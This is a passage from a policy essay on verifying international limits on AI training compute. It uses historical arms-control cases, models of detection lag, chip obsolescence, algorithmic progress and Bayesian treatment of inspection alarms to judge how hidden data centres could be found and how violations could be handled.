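Defectors were also slow to come forward. The Iraqi engineer who described the electromagnetic programme fled about nine years after it began. Kamel defected ten years after the biological programme restarted. Pasechnik defected at least 15 years after Biopreparat was set up, and Alibek at least 18. The engineer left after Iraq lost a war, and Alibek left after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI inspectorate could not count on such upheavals. Rewards and asylum might bring informants forward sooner, but we cannot estimate from these cases how much sooner.

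### The programmes missing from the table

The table includes only programs that were discovered, so the true average lag is probably longer than the average in these cases. The table also leaves out small projects that governments abandoned early, which could make its average too long.

More formal estimates have the same problem. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear secret nuclear efforts that outsiders uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Excluding the two that began before 1991 leaves about 0.06 a year, which they use to support an assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year. But this count includes only discovered efforts, so if half of all attempts stayed hidden, the true rate would be twice as high.

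Baker gives two reasons to think few successful nuclear programmes remain secret. Countries want bombs partly for deterrence and prestige, which depend on others knowing the bombs exist, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Even so, two of the ten states known to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce them. A government with a forbidden AI model would have less reason to announce it, because it could secretly use the model for research or cyberattacks.

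### How Baker counted failures

Baker's tally is the best evidence that strong verification works. For each of three kinds of nuclear agreement, Baker took the strongest verification system in wide use and looked for serious violations it had failed to detect, relying mainly on reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. None of the three systems had a known major failure. The sensor network for nuclear tests, for instance, detected all six North Korean tests.

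Under the older safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. They did catch North Korea's false plutonium declaration.

But the strong systems have had few real tests. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or operate a secret plant for making nuclear material while the Protocol was in force. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections between Washington and Moscow, the only accusation of serious secret cheating that either side has made is the US claim that Russia developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty.

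Some of the detections Baker counts took years. The United States accused Russia about five years after work on the missile began. Baker tentatively judges this adequate, because testing seems to have continued for two more years and Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. Baker also credits the Protocol with exposing undeclared nuclear work in Iran, though it was unclear at the time how old that work was. One of the sites, Varamin, had closed at least 16 years before inspectors found uranium there. A verifier of AI compute limits could match this record of no known major failures and still discover a training run only years after it finished.

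### A simple model of discovery

The simplest way to turn a lag into a probability is to assume that a project is equally likely to be discovered at any moment. If the mean lag is *m* years, then:

probability of still being hidden after *t* years = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If hidden projects take five years to detect on average, about what the United States needed for the Russian missile, a project has an 82 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 55 percent chance for three. Half of such projects would be found within three and a half years.

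| Mean lag | Hidden for 3 months | Hidden for 1 year | Hidden for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 88% | 61% | 22% |
| 5 years | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 10 years | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Assuming a constant chance of discovery is too simple because the risk changes as a project goes on. A new data centre is easiest to notice during construction, and a project buys most of its chips early. Discoveries also come in bursts, when a war or a political collapse exposes several secrets at once.

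Projects also differ in how well their owners hide them. Suppose half are careless, with a mean lag of one year, and half are careful, with a mean of nine. The overall mean is still five years, but the chance of staying hidden for three years falls from 55 to 38 percent. Almost all the projects that stay hidden that long are careful ones. Outsiders would find 37 percent of all projects in the first year, but only 14 percent of those still hidden in the fourth. A search that starts with quick successes could therefore slow down while well-hidden projects are still running.

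### Lags compared with a training run

Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden for nine or ten years, but the work was so slow that Iraq still had no bomb when the programme was discovered. Davis and Kay report that Iraq began installing separators at Tarmiya in January 1990, at about one a month, in a hall designed for 70. At that pace, it would not have filled the hall until late 1995.

An AI project could finish much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building. At the speeds assumed throughout, a cluster that size would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Construction and training together would take 14 months. With a mean detection lag of five years, the project would have about an 80 percent chance of staying hidden until the run was complete.

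Huawei's site at Horinger was slower. It reached 81,000 H100-equivalents nearly three years after land clearing began, and would need about another year for the same run. A secret project at that pace would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of finishing unseen. A developer with 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month. If installing the chips took two more months, the developer would have a 95 percent chance of finishing unseen.

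These examples apply the same lag to sites of every size, which understates how well satellites can detect large ones. Analysts would probably notice a site with 100,000 chips within months, but might never notice one with 1,000. If inspectors can visit within days of a suspicion, years need not pass between suspicion and proof, so the more relevant measure for large sites is how soon outsiders become suspicious.

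A government could also have far more than 100,000 chips. A commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A*, which sets out open questions about the *AI 2040* scenario, cites the team's median estimate that a secret Chinese project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That many could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. According to a reply, the figure does not yet account for detection, so it estimates how many chips China might divert, some of which could be found before they were used.

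### Would a covert AI project leak?

One argument for expecting quick discovery is that big projects leak. In the roughly three years the Manhattan Project took to build the first atomic bombs, Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enrichment. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that most of the spies acted out of political conviction. The project needed scarce experts too badly to be selective, and several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies. A government rushing to build a forbidden AI system might face the same problems. The leaks went only to Moscow, but under an American-Chinese agreement, a leak to the rival government would be enough to expose a violation.

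Intelligence has also improved since most of these programmes began, thanks to commercial satellites and, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues, the growing volume of public data.

The table gives only weak support to the idea that larger programmes are discovered sooner. Iraq's nuclear programme and Biopreparat each employed roughly 30,000 people, yet they stayed hidden for 9 to 18 years. Iraq's biological programme, which had a staff of ten at the end of 1985 and about 18 at its next site, stayed hidden for a similar length of time. Eight cases are too few to rule out an effect of size, and all the governments controlled their people tightly.

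The opposing argument is that a covert AI project would need less time and, as AI systems take over research, fewer people. In the same discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team says that covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal began after AI had started to speed up its own development. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario argues that if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build a superhuman system, the American and Chinese governments could each run one without the other knowing.

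The second argument is more convincing about timing than about staff. Most defectors came forward long after an AI project would have finished. But even a project with hardly any researchers would need workers to deliver the chips, wire the building and maintain the cooling, and those workers could reveal it.

### Does AI help hiders or finders?

AI could also change the search for hidden programs. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available while flooding analysts with disinformation and noise. It adds that security services could use crime-prediction tools to work out where a foreign intelligence officer will operate. That would make it harder to run human sources, whose information settled many of the earlier cases.

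Allison and Herzog model this contest for nuclear weapons. They give hiders a score of 20 and finders a score of 50 in 2025. The hiders' score rises steadily towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and other useful tools for commercial reasons. The finders' score rises in two small upgrades, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or half an attempt per decade. The table shows how many attempts would go undetected, and how far three larger and mostly earlier upgrades would help. The crossover times are for the two small upgrades.

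| Hiders' tools initially double every | Hiders overtake finders after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With larger upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the fastest case, four out of five attempts go undetected, and the larger upgrades delay the crossover by only about four months. If more states try to build a bomb once hiding becomes easy, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case rises to 1.44.

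In the model, finders ten points ahead detect about 98 percent of attempts, and finders ten points behind detect about 12 percent. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when the hiders overtake the finders, and the assumed scores and growth rates determine when that happens. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the question, not as a forecast.

Allison and Herzog's findings concern bomb programmes, which differ from covert AI projects. AI might replace some of the experts a bomb programme needs but not the uranium, and a covert AI project would likewise still need chips. More usefully for compute limits, Allison and Herzog find that when hiders improve quickly, introducing a better detection method two years sooner reduces the risk more than doubling the method's effect. Governments that expect to need methods for finding hidden data centres should therefore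 start developing those methods before they have an agreement to enforce.

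## Judging what hidden compute is worth after several years

A hidden project with a mean detection lag of five years has a better than even chance of going undetected for three years. How much that matters depends on what its assets are still worth by then.

### How weapons stocks age

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in plutonium bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A hidden stock of 8 kg would lose about 2 grams in a decade. If North Korea had left a bomb's worth of plutonium out of its 1992 declaration, that plutonium would be almost as useful today as it was then.

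Other weapons materials don't keep as well. Many modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to make the explosion more powerful. About 5.5 percent of it decays each year, so the owner has to keep making or buying more, and each delivery gives outsiders another chance to notice.

Some of Iraq's chemical weapons lasted much longer than others, so the danger from a missing shell depended on what Iraq had put in it. Much of Iraq's nerve agent was impure and broke down quickly. But when UN inspectors tested mustard gas from old Iraqi shells in early 2003, it was still about 97 percent pure.

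### How long chips last

In 2024, Meta reported 148 faulty chips and 72 faults in the chips' memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. If every fault ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year and half would be gone in just over seven years, faster than tritium decays. The true loss is probably lower because operators can fix some faults, though older chips may fail more often.

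A cheat could set spares aside and take parts from failed servers. Losing software support would take longer to become a problem. Nvidia released its V100 chip in 2017 and didn't drop it from new versions of its programming software until 2025, and owners can still use the old versions.

Investors debate how long chips last because the answer affects technology companies' profits. Cloud companies used to assume about six years. Shine's *AI's US$400b problem*, a news report from December 2025, quotes Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who thinks wear and obsolescence make that figure hard to defend. But Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, thinks these fears are overstated (Fortune, 2025). It says better software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

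Much of this dispute concerns profit, which matters less to a cheat. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, cites Titan, an American supercomputer that its owners retired while it still worked because a newer machine was a better use of their money. A government that could not openly buy new chips would keep the old ones running. Those chips could stay useful for a while even for the largest training runs. IFP, a Washington think tank, says past generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for about four years.

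### If declared compute keeps growing

Hidden chips that still work can become less important as everyone else gets more chips. Suppose a government hid 100,000 H100-equivalents when the world had 20 million, or 0.5 percent of the total. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it tripled every year, the hidden share would fall to about 0.02 percent after three years.

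Growth now seems slightly slower. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity most recently grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the hidden share would be about 0.03 percent after three years. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, which is as much as the whole hidden stock every five days.

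Old chips fall behind even faster at running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to an Epoch index that includes both factors.

Such growth can't continue for long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt improves only 34 percent a year, so 2.6-fold annual growth nearly doubles the chips' electricity use each year. The *AI 2040* scenario assumes slower growth, to 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Even then, the 100,000 hidden chips would be 0.05 percent of the total.

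### If the agreement freezes compute

If the parties stop adding chips and their hidden and declared chips wear out at the same rate, the hidden share stays at 0.5 percent. Meanwhile, researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better training data.

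Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the yearly gain from algorithmic progress at between 2.8 and 4 times. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a known level of ability. Its figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels of ability.

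The table follows the 100,000 hidden chips under both kinds of agreement. The last two columns show how many H100s would have been needed at the start to do the same work, assuming that no chips fail and that the cheat obtains every improvement.

| Years after the deal | Hidden share if declared compute grows 2.6× a year | Hidden share if it is frozen | Equivalent chips, methods improving 1.6× a year | Equivalent chips, methods improving 3× a year |
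|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.5% | 160,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 410,000 | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 1 million | 24 million |

Chip failures would not cancel these gains. If 9 percent of the hidden chips failed each year, the remaining chips could do more each year as long as methods improved by more than about 10 percent annually. A research ban would have to be extremely effective to hold progress below that rate, and it would not stop the cheat's own researchers.

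The rate under a freeze would probably be closer to the lower estimates than to 60. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers. If everyone else had stopped, a cheat would have no stronger model to copy.

Obsolescence therefore protects an agreement that lets declared compute grow, as long as the main danger is that a cheat gets ahead, because the other parties would have far more chips and better models. Under a freeze, the other parties would stop advancing while the cheat's chips became more productive.

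Growth in the number of chips other people own offers much less protection if the danger is that anyone builds a certain kind of AI at all, because the hidden chips can still do the same work. With methods improving threefold a year, about 3,700 chips could do after three years what took 100,000 at the start. That many chips would need less than 4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres.

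### Why the AI 2040 authors let compute grow

*AI 2040* favors growth largely for this reason. Its deal adds declared chips quickly and slows research into better methods. *Additional Research for Plan A*, by a member of the *AI 2040* team, explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

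That estimate depends on controlling research as well as chips. A commenter asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering forbidden methods. One response, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the leading models have been rare. Even if they remain rare, steady progress could reduce the compute needed by enough to matter. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal between parties who distrust each other becomes impossible once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, and treats this as a reason to finish the deal's work within a few decades.

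The researcher Tom Davidson objects that growth is also dangerous because the extra chips are "dry tinder", which governments could quickly turn to forbidden work if the deal collapsed. A country with 100 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven hours. *Additional Research for Plan A* suggests studying a version of the deal that limits compute instead of letting it grow, which would be easier to enforce. That version would leave fewer chips to misuse after a collapse, but it would give up much of the protection that growth provides against hidden chips.

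### Trained models don't wear out

The main objection to relying on obsolescence is that a cheat needs the chips only until the model is finished. The weights are a file, so the owner can copy them perfectly and keep them for as long as some machine can read them.

A secretly trained model can still lose its lead. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that models small enough for a home computer are at most a year behind. The secret model would probably lose its lead about as quickly if other developers kept improving theirs. Under a freeze, it could stay ahead for as long as the others complied.

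Using the model also takes fewer chips than training it. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, an H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could produce about 50 tokens a second. A thousand chips could run the equivalent of a thousand copies, each writing faster than any person. After training, the cheat could leave the large site for a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

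The cheat could also improve the stored model with newer methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A thousand H100s could reach that limit in three days.

Stored weights also weaken the case for growth. Compute may not spread to covert projects, but someone can steal a model that took millions of chips to train. In *AI 2040*, guards search people for USB drives, and network connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades. Astral Codex Ten describes these measures as a way to contain the AIs, but they would also hinder human thieves. Such slow connections would be hard to combine with serving customers. A connection that took ten years to send two terabytes would carry about 6 kilobytes a second, and a busy chatbot service sends far more than that.

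### When a cheat would start

A cheat with few chips may do better to wait. Suppose a run would take *D* years with today's methods, and methods improve by a factor of *a* each year. If the cheat waits *t* years and then uses the best methods available, the run ends after:

finishing time = *t* + *D* / *a*ᵗ

The cheat finishes soonest by waiting to start the run until it would take no more than 1/ln(*a*) years, where *a* is the factor by which methods improve each year. That is about 11 months if methods improve threefold a year, or just over two years at Gundlach's rate of 1.6. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* describes a similar limit for developers who expect better hardware. In the simplest version of its model, no run should last longer than 42.6 months, and growing budgets or better methods are further reasons to delay.

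| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP today | Best wait if methods improve 3× a year | Equivalent model finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | None | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 80 years | 4 years | 5 years |

A stock of 1,000 chips that seems harmless when the deal begins could therefore matter five years later. The table leaves out chip failures, which would lengthen the later runs somewhat, and the risk that inspectors find the chips during the wait.

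How soon a cheat has reason to use its hidden compute depends on the type of agreement. Under a freeze, it loses little by waiting, because nobody else is moving ahead. If declared compute is growing, the cheat's relative position worsens every month, so its best chance to train a leading model comes early. A government that expected an agreement allowing growth might start its training run before signing.

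### What resupply reveals

If the total stock grew 2.6 times a year, a cheat with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to add 160,000 in the first year, about 420,000 in the second and more than a million in the third to keep its 0.5 percent share. The third year's purchases would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. Under a freeze, the cheat could keep its share by replacing failed chips, at most about 9,000 a year by the Meta figures. Spares hidden at the start could cover several years of failures.

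Every new shipment to a hidden project is another chance for inspectors to discover it. If each shipment had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the project, it would have a 36 percent chance of staying hidden after 20 shipments. A project that bought everything beforehand would avoid this risk. Resupply therefore helps inspectors most when the cheat is ambitious and the industry is growing, and least when the cheat is patient and a freeze is in place.

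Retired chips would be an obvious source. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract them from its totals because they have little effect on a stock that is growing so fast. They would matter a great deal to an inspectorate, though. If owners retired the 20 million H100-equivalents in this example and 1 percent went missing on the way to the scrapyard, a cheat could gain 200,000, twice the original hidden stock. Inspectors therefore have another reason to watch the destruction of discarded chips, even those with little commercial value.

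### How often to look

If an agreement allows compute to grow, inspectors should search hardest for hidden compute before the agreement takes effect and in the first year or two, when a hidden stock is largest relative to everyone else's. After that, they could shift more effort to resupply and stolen models, but they could not stop searching, because even a small stock could run a stolen model.

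Under a freeze, inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted, and look for smaller sites each year. They could not rely on catching a training run in progress, because runs would get shorter. If training methods improved threefold a year, 100,000 chips that at first needed 9.5 months to train a 10²⁷ FLOP model could train an equally capable one in 11 days after three years. No inspectorate could search a whole country every week, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them.

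Repeating the same search would also add little, since a site hidden well enough to escape it once would probably escape it again. New methods would help more, and analysts could apply them to old satellite images as well as new ones. A site that was hard to recognise in 2027 might be easy to find in the same images with 2030 software.

Inspectors would also need their own measure of algorithmic progress, because published estimates range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 per year. Once a year, they could have developers rebuild a known model at a monitored site with the best current methods and record how much compute it took. If the amount had fallen by two-thirds since the last test, they would know to look for sites a third as large as before.

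## Deciding what to do on incomplete evidence

Most searches for hidden compute would leave inspectors with a suspicion they could neither prove nor dismiss. The parties would then have to choose between waiting for better evidence, which gives a cheating state more time, and acting at once, which may punish an innocent one.

### After detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, asked in a 1961 article what should happen after a violation is detected. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) had already argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state expects to lose more from detection than it gains by cheating.

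Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé doubted that detection would deter cheating. People around the world soon forget a violation, and the injured government may let it pass to protect policies it cares about more. That government can also restore the military balance by building the weapons it had given up. But then the violator risks little, since it gains if nobody notices and is back where it started if somebody does. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to do more than restore the balance, which means spending more on its military and risking an arms race.

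Restoring the balance would work even worse under a compute limit. The injured party could resume its own training, but the cheat would keep its head start. If the parties had signed because they thought models above the limit were dangerous to everyone, a second such model would add to the danger. Penalties would therefore have to take something from the cheat, such as chips or trade.

As of 2001, Roberts could find few cases of a cheating state returning to compliance without a change of regime. Force is not a dependable last resort either. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that US and Israeli attacks have not ended Iran's nuclear programme.

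### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium work also barred it from building new reactors of the same type. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system.

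North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. In March 1999 it dropped the demand and agreed to a visit. A team of 14 went in May and spent two days underground, choosing its own route, measuring every tunnel and filming. The State Department found that almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment (reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). The United States concluded that the site did not violate the deal "at present".

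Empty tunnels can be fitted out later, so the Americans had also negotiated a right to return. They went back in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to the State Department (2000).

The price of this access depends on whether food aid counts as part of the payment. The formal price was a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the visit, worth about the $300 million it had first asked for. The United States insisted that food was not part of the bargain. CBS News reported that the United States had pledged 500,000 tons during the talks, but it might have sent the food anyway, because a famine was then killing huge numbers of North Koreans.

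The visit removed a suspicion that could have wrecked the 1994 deal, though North Korea's state news agency enjoyed the Americans' embarrassment. But it gave no information about other sites, and within four years the United States was accusing North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. The visit came nine months after the press reports, which is almost long enough for a site with 100,000 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

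### The arsenal Iraq no longer had

Before the invasion of March 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had hundreds of tons of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of their evidence was gaps in old accounts. UNSCOM had reported in January 1999 that Iraq could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and UNSCOM had never been able to confirm how much VX nerve agent Iraq had destroyed.

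Other evidence was new but ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought artillery rockets were more likely, and the IAEA told the Security Council before the war that it had found no sign that the tubes were for anything other than rockets. Analysts also saw a type of water truck parked near ammunition depots as a sign of chemical weapons, because crews could use it for decontamination.

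Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN a recording in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Powell presented this as concealment. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later US military study that found he had misread it. Iraq was by then trying to cooperate, but its cooperation looked like more deceit because it had a record of deceiving inspectors.

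David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, said the pre-war assessments had been "almost all wrong" (The Washington Times, 2004). Under his successor, Charles Duelfer, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not made more (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). The group found no chemical weapons at the depots with the water trucks, and it found other plausible explanations for what had been seen there.

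Even this was a judgement, not proof. Iraq had so many munitions that the group's experts fully examined fewer than one in 400 of its weapons caches. The group found dozens of old chemical shells and rockets, but never established what had happened to the 550 mustard shells. Most officials said the shells had burned in an accident, but the former head of Iraq's military industries said Iraq had kept them. Duelfer told the Senate he could not rule out hidden stocks but did not believe there were any, RFE/RL reported.

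### Why Iraq did not prove its innocence

Iraq had destroyed the weapons in a way that left little evidence of their destruction. In late June 1991, after Kay's team photographed the convoy near Fallujah, the leadership panicked. According to the Duelfer report, an official ordered the scientist Mahmud Bilal to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Bilal replied that this was impossible and got help from the air force and the missile troops. In the rush, they overlooked ten tons of an ingredient for mustard gas until a month later. No inspector watched the destruction, and Duelfer's team had to rely heavily on Bilal's account, although UN excavations had confirmed parts of it, for example by finding the remains of at least 43 of 45 special missile warheads.

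Iraq told UNSCOM about some of this destruction in March 1992. It left out the biological weapons because admitting it had destroyed them would have revealed that it had made them. After Hussein Kamel's defection exposed that lie in 1995, other governments had little reason to believe Iraq's other claims.

Saddam Hussein also had reasons to avoid complete openness. Duelfer called the disarmament a "tactical retreat" (quoted by the Acronym Institute), meant to get sanctions lifted while Iraq kept the knowledge to start again. The Duelfer report adds that rivalry with Iran strongly influenced Saddam's views on these weapons, and a plainly disarmed Iraq would have looked weaker to Iran. Unrestricted inspections also threatened the secrecy that protected Saddam personally.

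Saddam may have assumed that the Americans already knew the weapons were gone, and so seen less need to prove it. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

### What an alarm is worth

Analysts can put numbers on such problems with Bayes' rule, which combines what they believed before a test with how reliable the test is:

probability of cheating after an alarm = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

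Here *p* is the prior, the probability of cheating before the test. The hit rate *h* is the chance that the test flags a cheat, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the chance that it flags an innocent site.

Suppose an informant's tip leads inspectors to think there is a 10 percent chance that a data centre is hiding a forbidden training run. They compare its power use with its declared jobs, using a test that detects 80 percent of hidden runs and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. If the test raises an alarm, the probability of a hidden run rises to 64 percent.

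Now suppose they run the same test on 1,000 data centres, only one of which is breaking the limits. They should expect about 50 false alarms, and each flagged site has only a 1.6 percent chance of being the violator. This chance is lower than before because the prior has fallen from one in ten to one in a thousand.

False alarms would be common under a compute limit because nearly all large data centres do lawful work. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Any of them might produce an odd power reading or refuse to explain one.

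Inspectors could cut false alarms by visiting only sites that fail several tests. The table assumes that the tests are equally good and their errors are unrelated.

| Tests a site must fail before a visit | Innocent sites visited | Chance of visiting the guilty site | Chance that a visited site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | Usually none | 51% | 80% |

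Each extra test clears more innocent owners but gives the cheat another chance to go undetected. If inspectors waited until they were 80 percent sure, they would miss the cheat about half the time. The gain from extra tests would also be smaller in practice than in the table, because some errors would affect more than one test. For example, a faulty cooling system could make both the power and the heat readings look suspicious.

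### Missing records from a known cheat

The same rule helps show what went wrong over Iraq. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a state has kept its banned weapons or destroyed them. If it kept them, there is a 95 percent chance that it cannot produce good records of their destruction. If it destroyed them in front of inspectors, that chance might be only 10 percent. Missing records would then raise the probability that it still has the weapons from 50 to 90 percent.

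But Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret and in a hurry. If a state that did so would lack good records 80 percent of the time, their absence raises the probability only to 54 percent. Saddam's government also gave many orders through hints, and the Duelfer report warns that a failure to find documents in such a system is "not meaningful one way or the other".

A record of cheating should raise an analyst's prior that a state is violating a treaty, because a state that has cheated once is more likely to cheat again. It should also make missing records count for less as evidence, because a former cheat often has none to show, whether or not it still has the weapons. Many analysts of Iraq saw only the first effect. Some also counted Iraq's deceit twice, first as a reason to expect weapons and then as a reason to interpret trucks and intercepted orders as signs of them.

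Searches that find nothing should also change analysts' confidence. Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that a state has hidden weapons, and that each visit to a suspected site would have a 20 percent chance of finding some if they existed. After ten visits that find nothing, the analysts should be only about 30 percent sure. UN inspectors went to several hundred Iraqi sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpile, yet American confidence hardly fell.

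A compute inspectorate would face the same difficulty if a state admitted that it had once hidden chips but said it had since scrapped them. The inspectorate should ask for the remains. If the state can't produce them, the inspectorate should investigate further, but it shouldn't take their absence as proof that the chips are still running.

### What counts as a serious violation

Allan Krass argued in a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that the only standard of verification that had proved workable was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. He thought a system that treated every possible violation as equally important would not survive the political tension it created.

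The significance of missing chips depends on the compute limit. One missing server with eight H100s is trivial if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, those chips are a tenth of what a cheater needs to exceed it within a year.

The parties would have to agree on such lines before any dispute, because governments that want a different outcome will exploit whatever is vague. Daley gives an example from the test-ban debates. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The method was real, but how much of the remaining risk to accept was not a purely scientific question.

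An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP might use a scale like this one. Two of its penalties, closer inspection and the loss of market access, come from Daley.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Late report or a few missing chips | The owner corrects the record, and inspectors count the site more often |
| Unexplained gap of more than 8,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what a one-year run needs | Inspectors visit within days, and the owner pauses the site if they cannot get in |
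| Undeclared site with working chips | Inspectors seal the chips, and the other party gains extra visits across the country |
| Forbidden run, under way or finished | The site shuts down, and the state gives up chips and loses access to the other party's market |

Inspectors would have to add up small gaps across sites, or a cheat could take 7,000 chips from each of a dozen sites. The response in the last row would also come too late if the model already existed, because nobody can confirm that its owner has deleted every copy.

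### Who judges, and how quickly

Iklé wrote that the public must find the evidence of a violation authoritative and impartial. The United States has often failed to convince even its friends. Roberts cites the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviets and their allies were using toxins called "yellow rain" in Asia, and the 1998 bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that the US government linked to chemical weapons. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

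Daley proposes a technical secretariat that both sides govern. It could report what it had measured and how sure it was, and leave the governments to decide the penalty. But if it needed both governments' consent before acting, the accused government could block it. To prevent this, the parties could agree that the responses in the table take effect unless both governments vote to stop them.

Private consultation should usually come first. It resolved most complaints under SALT I, and it lets a government correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment. But one American defence secretary called the SALT commission a "diplomatic carpet" for hiding Soviet violations, and the Soviet Union admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation only six years after its discovery. A compute agreement could allow a week for explanations while inspectors watched the site, and then require a visit.

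An agreement should also set the price of access in advance. A week's pause at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost its owner about $34 million in lost rent, roughly a ninth of what North Korea first asked for access to Kumchang-ri. The parties could keep a fund to compensate owners when inspectors found nothing. Owners would then have less reason to resist inspections, and inspectors could risk more false alarms.

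### Patience and short timetables

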